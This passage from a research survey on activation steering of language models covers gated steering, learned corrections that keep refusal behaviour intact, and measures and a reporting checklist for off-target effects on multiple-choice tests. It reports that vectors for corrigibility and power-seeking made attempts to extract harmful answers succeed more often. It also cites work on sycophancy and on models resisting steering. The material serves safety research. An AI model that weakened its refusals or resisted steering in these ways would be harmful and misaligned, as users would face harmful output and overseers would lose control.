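Steering lowered MMLU accuracy by almost the same amount with and without the gate, but toxicity was lower with it. An example with a harmless topic shows more clearly how the gate works. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary CAA, the model wrote about programming, while with the gated version it continued the story, even at twice the overall strength.

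The gate does not change the vector's direction, so on a question where it is fully open, C gains as much as it would without the gate. The gate could protect control questions on which the model's old answer is correct, but when every test question calls for steering, it should be open on all of them. The method also depends on the classifier, because if the two groups of texts are hard to separate, the gate stays near one half everywhere and has much the same effect as steering at a lower fixed strength.

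Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used four-option questions only to measure general ability, and did not examine how the gate affects the split among the answers. A study that examines this should apply the same gate to its random vectors and report the average gate value. Otherwise, it can't separate the benefit of choosing which questions to steer on from the benefit of steering less.

### Learning a correction under constraints

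If a researcher knows which behaviour a vector damages, they can train a correction to protect it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, do this for refusal. They learn a single direction r of length one and remove the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (r·v)r

Three kinds of prompt determine r. On harmful requests, the corrected model should be at least as likely as the unsteered model to begin a refusal. On prompts about the intended behaviour, its output distribution must stay close to the original steered model's. On harmless requests, it should not refuse more than the unsteered model does. The first requirement is the objective and the other two are constraints. During training, a constraint's weight rises while the model violates it and falls once it is met, so the researcher sets tolerances instead of fixed weights.

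Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, averaged over the vectors and seven kinds of prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
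| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept on average 88 to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. False refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate. Both constraints were necessary. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised them by 13 points, dropping the constraint on the intended effect reversed that effect, and dropping both raised false refusals by 50 points.

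In the smaller Qwen model, the corrected vector made harmful answers much rarer than they were without steering. That is good for safety, but it is still a side effect. The objective rewards refusal above the unsteered level. An objective meant to leave off-target options unchanged should penalise changes in both directions.

Adapting the method to a multiple-choice test would mean preserving the target option's gain while limiting how far each off-target option moves from the chosen baseline, with the options assigned to letters in several different ways. Li and Kasneci did not test this. Related methods change the whole vector or replace it. *OPIUM* (2026) trains a vector to match the steered model on target prompts and a safer reference on protected ones, while *STR* (2026) learns a new mapping from examples of the behaviour to preserve. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*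 (2026) penalises KL divergence from the unsteered model. This does not require specifying which behaviour to protect, but it also penalises the intended change.

### Choosing a remedy

A plain instruction is still the baseline that steering methods need to outperform. On BBQ's age items, instructing the model to abstain weakened its preference for stereotypes by 4.6 percentage points, more than any other intervention in that comparison. Adding the ordinary steering vector to the instruction reduced stereotyped answers further, but only because the model abstained more often, and its remaining answers became more stereotyped.

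The gradient vector reduced the preference for stereotypes on age items by 3.1 to 3.5 points without making the model abstain more often. The instruction achieved a similar reduction of 4.6 points, although on different test items. A vector may therefore be worth the extra effort when abstaining is a wrong answer, but prompting was safer on the broader set of side effects that Yang and colleagues measured.

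| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Off-target effect it addresses | Tests on a choice among three or more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual steering | Final state and unembedding | High for every steered token | Leakage to unrelated outputs | None on listed answers |
| Gradient vector | Gradients through the model | About twice the time to build | Moves to "unknown" | BBQ, three answers |
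| Letter-balanced vector | Activations | Four to six times the runs to build | Following letters | NormBank, three answers, with the third left out of the score |
| Dynamic scaling | Activations and control examples | Very low | Damage where no steering is needed | Only as a test of general ability |
| Constrained correction | Gradients and prompts for each constraint | A training run for each vector | Loss of a named behaviour | None |
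| Prompt instruction | The prompt | A few extra tokens | Depends on the wording | BBQ, three answers |

For a lettered test, researchers should balance the letters first, because this is easy and the other methods can otherwise preserve a vector that mainly shifts the model's preference among letters. If an off-target option still gains probability under every lettering, they should include that option in the contrast before training a correction. A gate makes sense only if the model will also receive questions that need no steering. Dual steering is most useful when the answers are words or images and only the final probabilities matter.

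## Reporting the trade-off

Each remedy in the previous section reduces some off-target effects but leaves others, so a study has to report both what its steering achieved and what else changed. No source has established a reporting standard for questions with several options. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) offers a five-item checklist, and Gao and colleagues set out the evidence that each kind of claim needs. Both mainly address whether a vector merely promotes a label. Neither covers how the off-target options divide the remaining probability, so this report makes its own recommendation on that point.

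### Probabilities and changed answers

The basic record is each option's actual probability on every question, before and after steering, and the sum of those probabilities across the listed options. If the answers' letters rotate between questions, a paper should report averages both by the answer's meaning and by its letter.

Publishing the results for each question takes little effort and lets readers calculate measures that the researchers left out. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models towards honesty, partly does this. Besides a combined score, it reports how often answers flipped on the target questions, how often they flipped the wrong way, and how often they flipped on control questions.

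Unlike average probabilities, a matrix of counts shows which answers changed into which. In this invented example with 200 questions, A to D stand for the answers themselves, regardless of the letters they were listed under, and B is the target.

| Answer before steering | A after | B after | C after | D after | Not on the list | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 120 |
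| B (target) | 2 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total after | 63 | 92 | 37 | 6 | 2 | 200 |

C's total rose only from 30 answers to 37, although 25 answers moved to C and 18 moved away from it. The target also lost 10 of its original 40 answers.

Yuan and Vlachos report a real case in which overall accuracy obscures most of an intervention's effect. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 16,384 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The model handled valid inferences almost perfectly but never recognised a contradiction. Adding a constant to the logit of "contradiction" on every question corrected 4,957 answers but caused about 5,200 new errors, so overall accuracy changed only from 69.6% to 68.3%.

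A steering vector had much the same effect. When Yuan and Vlachos added it only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy on those questions rose from zero to 100%. When they added it to 500 valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model wrongly labeled 298 of them contradictions. They therefore recommend testing a vector on related questions that the model already answers correctly, plotting how often it gives each label, and comparing the vector with simply changing the label's logit.

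### Summary measures

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the probability of option i before steering and qᵢ is its probability afterwards. The probabilities before and after steering are each rescaled to sum to one over the list. The target is option t. The proportional baseline for an off-target option i is bᵢ = pᵢ(1 − qₜ)/(1 − pₜ).

| Measure | Definition | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
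| Target gain | qₜ − pₜ | How much more likely the target became | Common practice |
| Target's share of the moved probability | Target's gain divided by the summed gains of all options that gained | How much of the gain went to the intended answer | Recommendation |
| Misplaced probability | Half the sum of the absolute differences between qᵢ and bᵢ over the off-target options | How much probability would have to move between them to restore the baseline | Recommendation |
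| Off-target KL divergence | Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/r′ᵢ), where rᵢ and r′ᵢ are an off-target option's shares of the off-target total before and after | How far the balance among the off-target options changed | Adapted from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) shift | Average KL divergence of the old and new distributions from the midpoint between them | How much the whole distribution changed, in any direction | Gao and colleagues |
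| Wrong-way share | Share of questions on which the target lost probability | How often steering backfired | Adapted from Tan and colleagues |

Both divergences are in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The JS shift can't exceed about 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few questions with extreme values can dominate its average. A study should report the median as well.

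Reports should also give the target gain in actual probabilities, because rescaling hides any probability lost to tokens outside the list. For the target's share, a simple solution is to treat all tokens outside the list as one more option. The share isn't meaningful when the target loses probability, so those questions belong in the wrong-way count.

The misplaced probability and both divergences should be calculated for each question and then averaged, because opposite changes on different questions cancel out if the probabilities are averaged first.

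### Why the measures disagree

In the earlier example with pushes of −1, 1, 0.6 and −0.2, the model starts with 60% on A, 20% on B, 15% on C and 5% on D. The table gives four measures for the same vector at three strengths.

| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B (target) | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| Target's share of the moved probability | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Off-target KL divergence | 0.25 nats | 1.03 nats | 2.14 nats |
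| Misplaced probability | 17 points | 18 points | 15 points |
| KL divergence with A and B merged | 0.03 nats | 0.04 nats | 0.07 nats |

The setting α = 3 is the best by the target's share but by far the worst by off-target KL divergence. The misplaced probability differs little across the three settings.

The target's share improves because B keeps gaining while C falls back from 25% to 18%, which cuts C's net gain from 10 points to 3. The share counts only net gains, so it doesn't reflect how the other options divide what they have left.

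The KL divergence measures only how the probability outside B is divided among the other options. C has 19% of that probability before steering, 51% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 3, where A has almost none left. With constant pushes, this divergence can't fall as α rises, so a researcher who minimised it alone would always choose the weakest steering.

The misplaced probability accounts for how much probability the off-target options still have. At α = 3 their relative probabilities are badly distorted, but together they have only 19% of the total, so less can be misplaced. This is probably the best single measure for someone who cares about the answers the model will give. The KL divergence is more useful for studying how the vector works, or if the target might later be removed from the list.

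The last row shows that "KL divergence" is too vague a label. That row follows *The Information Geometry of Softmax* in treating the old and new answers as one entry, so the ideal is a transfer from A to B that leaves C and D unchanged. By that standard, the vector does little harm at any of the three strengths. Reversing the order of the two distributions also changes the off-target figure at α = 3 from 2.14 to 1.40 nats. A study should therefore state its baseline, which options it included and which distribution came first.

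Similar disagreements occur in real data. When Gao and colleagues steered with only the small component that moves the letters, the JS shift was 0.103 nats, and the gap between the target's old letter and its rival's grew by 0.207. Random vectors confined to the same subspace produced a similar JS shift of 0.091, but the gap grew by only 0.009. The random vectors moved nearly as much probability, but not towards the target's old letter. Random controls therefore need the full set of measures, because their target gain alone would make these vectors look almost inert.

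Combining the target and off-target effects into one score hides the trade-off again. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a net steering effect for written responses. A judge compares steered and unsteered responses, and the score is the rate at which the steered one puts more emphasis on the target value, minus the average rate for the other values. A method that increases emphasis on every value equally correctly scores zero. But a method with rates of 80% for the target value and 50% for the others has the same score as one with 95% and 65%, although the second has more spillover. The score is useful as a supplement to the two rates.

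### Results for each question

Tan and colleagues introduced much of the current practice in 2024. They plotted the average logit difference between the two answers at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and called the slope of the best-fitting line the steerability. They also calculated a slope for each question and called a question anti-steerable if its slope was negative.

The spread of slopes across questions matters as much as the average slope. On some datasets the slopes clustered around one value, but on others, including a test of preference for immediate rewards, they formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. When there are two clusters, the average describes neither group of questions well.

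Braun reports three figures in his thesis: the change in the logit difference at one strength, the share of questions on which that change is negative, and the slope. In a related paper, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, even though vectors built from each of the seven prompt formats had a positive average effect.

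With several options, "the wrong way" needs a more careful definition. Suppose the target is B, and a vector lowers A's logit by 2, raises C's by 2 and leaves B's and D's unchanged. The margin between B and A grows by 2, so the question counts as a success under the two-option definition. But from the same starting probabilities, B's probability falls from 20% to 14%, while C's rises to 77%. It makes more sense to count a question as anti-steerable if the target's probability falls, and to report separately how often an off-target option gained more than the target.

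Off-target probabilities need a full curve rather than a slope, because they can rise and then fall as α increases. In the worked example, C's probability gains 10 points by α = 1 but later falls, so a line fitted to it at α = 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a slope of only 0.8 points per unit of α. A slope is enough for the logit difference between B and A, which rises in a straight line when the pushes are constant.

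For the same reason, reports should give results separately for each assignment of letters to the options. The effect on the intended meaning was slightly positive on average across Gao and colleagues' five reassignments of the letters, but that average alone would hide the two reassignments that reversed the effect.

### Curves over strength

Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give an example of denser reporting in *CBMAS*. They steered GPT-2 Small, a much older model, at many closely spaced strengths and drew a response curve for each pair of layers: the one where they injected the vector and a later one where they read the logits. Their measures include the logit difference, the probability difference, the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and the rank of the answer. They also plotted results for a random vector and for one at right angles to the steering vector.

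When a vector for reassuring answers was added at the first layer, the curve was steep for logits read one layer later and nearly flat for logits read at the last layer. A single comparison before and after steering would not have shown this.

The method is still limited for studying off-target effects because its questions have only two answers and it measures only the next token. Ismail and colleagues also always make A the answer that shows the behaviour, both when they build the vector and when they test it. A vector that only promoted the letter A could produce similar curves, and flat curves for the two control vectors do not rule that out.

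Curves are more informative if each point comes with its matrix of changed answers. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the model's ability to recognise contradictions without damaging its valid inferences. Yet their table lists 100% accuracy on the source questions at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength they selected. According to the caption, they applied the steering to every question. If so, the three lower strengths avoided the damage, which contradicts the text. The counts of changed answers at each strength would resolve this discrepancy.

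### Comparing settings at equal target gain

A trade-off plot puts target gain on the horizontal axis and off-target change on the vertical axis. Each layer or method has its own curve, with the tested strengths marked along it. Settings on the same vertical line achieve the same gain, so readers can compare their off-target changes directly. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* plots its off-target measures this way against the probability of the target concept, with bands showing the uncertainty across contexts.

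Comparing vectors at equal α can reverse the result. For example, a second vector might lower A's logit by 0.5, raise B's and C's by 0.4 each, and leave D's unchanged.

| | First vector, α = 1 | Second vector, α = 1 | Second vector, α = 3.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 39% | 9% |
| B (target) | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 24% | 38% |
| D | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Misplaced probability | 17 points | 12 points | 29 points |

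At α = 1, the second vector misplaces less probability than the first only because it has a smaller effect overall. When each vector is scaled to bring B to 50%, the second misplaces far more. It cannot bring B above 57%, because it raises C just as much. If the study compares the vectors at 60%, it should report that the second did not reach that level.

Expressing α as relative strength removes differences in vector length, but two vectors of equal relative strength can still move the target by different amounts. A reasonable recommendation is to compare vectors at two or three target gains fixed in advance, such as 10, 20 and 30 points, interpolating between neighbouring strengths. If the target gain starts to fall as strength increases, the comparison should use the lowest strength that reaches the chosen gain. A prompt instruction has no adjustable strength, so it appears as a single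 point.

Yang and colleagues draw similar curves for their 23 methods, averaging eleven side effects into one score. They found that the ranking of methods depends on which side effect they measure, so separate panels for the main side effects are better than one combined axis.

Many studies instead report the strongest effect that stays above a quality threshold, but that result depends on the threshold chosen. Xenos and colleagues normally required scores of at least 85 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance to the prompt. In their emotion tests, raising the threshold from 75 to 90 cut the improvement from CAA by 94 percentage points and the improvement from their own method by 64. A weaker method lost nothing because its text already met the stricter threshold. Reporting the full curve lets readers apply their own quality threshold.

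A trade-off measured on one kind of prompt may not hold on another. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them in Gemma-2-2B in four other languages. The average-difference vector raised the target score about as much as it did in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much, by 0.61 and 0.58 on scales from 0 to 2. A similar gain in the target score is therefore weak evidence that the side effects are similar.

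### How the researchers chose the settings

Even a well-designed plot makes a method look better than it is if the researchers picked the method's layer after seeing the results. The highest of many scores probably includes some luck, as in Tang and colleagues' search over 27 layers, and a rival method tested at only one setting doesn't have that advantage.

Choosing the point with the least off-target change at each target gain produces a curve made up partly of points that did well by chance. The curve may look better than any layer would on new questions.

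*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) compares the layer ranked first by a geometric score with the best layer in a full sweep. In tests on written responses, the first-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement with one way of building vectors and 80% with another. Reporting the best layer would therefore typically make the improvement look 12 to 25% larger than reporting a layer chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Some of that difference is real, because some layers are better, but a user who has to choose a layer beforehand won't get all of it. Testing the three highest-ranked layers recovered nearly all of the best layer's improvement in both cases.

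Some papers acknowledge this problem. Yang and colleagues used the full set of English evaluation prompts to choose one steering strength per method for their generalisation tests, and they note that this may make the results optimistic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models resist steering, tried two layers for one model and kept the one with more resistance. For another model, it replaced the initial layer with one that gave clearer results, and it warns that this choice could introduce bias.

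*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a better format, separating the settings fixed in advance from those selected on a development set. The researchers set the layer by a rule based on the model's depth, without a search for each model. They chose the strength and the method of adding the vector on one small model and one dataset, then reused both everywhere else.

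Choosing settings because they give a strong effect limits what a study can conclude, even when the study uses separate data to choose them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) chose its task, layer and strength this way. It points out that its experiment can therefore show how steering works when it is effective, but not how often it succeeds.

For a fair control, we recommend putting random vectors through the same selection as the steering vector. If researchers choose the best of 60 settings for the steering vector, they should also choose the best of 60 for the random vectors, using the same rule, and test both on the same new questions. A common alternative is to shuffle the labels on the examples before building the vector, but this can fail. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the shuffled vector still turned every answer into "contradiction", while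 ordinary random vectors changed nothing.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gao and colleagues argue that a study's evidence should match the kind of control it claims. The first four rows below follow their table, and the other three extend it to choices among several options.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The target's score rose | Change in the target's margin, compared with random vectors of the same length | Gao and colleagues |
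| The vector follows meaning, not letters | The same vector under reassigned letters and rows, plus tests of layers and positions | Gao and colleagues |
| The vector responds to context | Matched situations that call for different answers | Gao and colleagues |
| Steering changes what the model writes | Open-ended responses, scored separately | Gao and colleagues |
| Steering works on most questions | Spread across questions and the wrong-way share | Practice in Tan and colleagues and Braun |
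| Most of the moved probability went to the target | Probability of every option and the total on the list | Recommendation |
| Steering left the other options in balance | Misplaced probability at a fixed target gain, compared with random vectors | Recommendation |

The fourth row is necessary because multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They measured the change in the margin between the two answers and had the models write free responses. Three language models rated 918 responses from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and their ratings agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

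| Behaviour | Multiple-choice test | Change in open-ended rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increased | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Increased strongly | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | Decreased slightly | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

On the multiple-choice test alone, the refusal vector would appear to work and the sycophancy vector would not. The written responses suggest the reverse. The two tests used different steering strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement, and the evidence covers only two related models. It is still enough to show that a multiple-choice result can't be treated as a measure of what the model will write.

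Conversely, an open-ended rating of one behaviour doesn't show how steering divides probability among listed answers. A study needs both an open-ended rating and a measurement of answer probabilities to support claims about both kinds of control.

### A specimen report

The invented results below are for the 200 questions in the matrix above. Probabilities are averaged over four ways of lettering the options, and each answer in the matrix is the option with the highest average probability. The random column shows the average result for five random vectors of the same length.

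| | Unsteered | Steered | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 52% | 31% | 49% |
| Probability of B (target) | 22% | 42% | 23% |
| Probability of C | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Probability of D | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Total on the list | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Target gain (95% interval) | – | 20 points (17 to 23) | 1 point |
| Lowest target gain under any lettering | – | 12 points | 0 points |
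| Target's share of the moved probability, from the averages | – | 83% | 33% |
| Misplaced probability, average per question | – | 13 points | 4 points |
| Off-target KL divergence, average per question | – | 0.20 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Questions on which the target lost probability | – | 34 of 200 (17%) | 88 of 200 (44%) |

A note on the settings would read: "We steered at layer 14 of 32, on the last prompt token, at a relative strength of 20%. We chose this setting from 60 candidates, using 200 other questions and a rule fixed in advance, and tested it once."

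These results support the claim that steering made B more likely under every lettering and on most questions, but not the claim that it preserved the balance among the other answers. C's average rose by only 3 points, but the misplaced probability is three times that of the random vectors, and the matrix shows 16 answers moving from A to C. To compare this vector with another method, the researchers would add a column for that method at a target gain of 20 points.

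The checklist below is a recommendation, not an established standard:

1. Publish the probability of every option on every question, with the total on the list.
2. Include the matrix of changed answers, with a column for responses outside the list.
3. Name the baseline for off-target effects and define each measure exactly.
4. Plot every option against strength for each layer tested, and plot target gain against off-target change.
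5. Compare methods at target gains fixed in advance.
6. Give the results for each lettering, the spread across questions and the wrong-way share.
7. Report the same measures for random vectors and for a prompt instruction.
8. List which settings were fixed in advance, which were selected, on what data and from how many candidates.
9. Test open-ended responses before making any claim about what the model writes.
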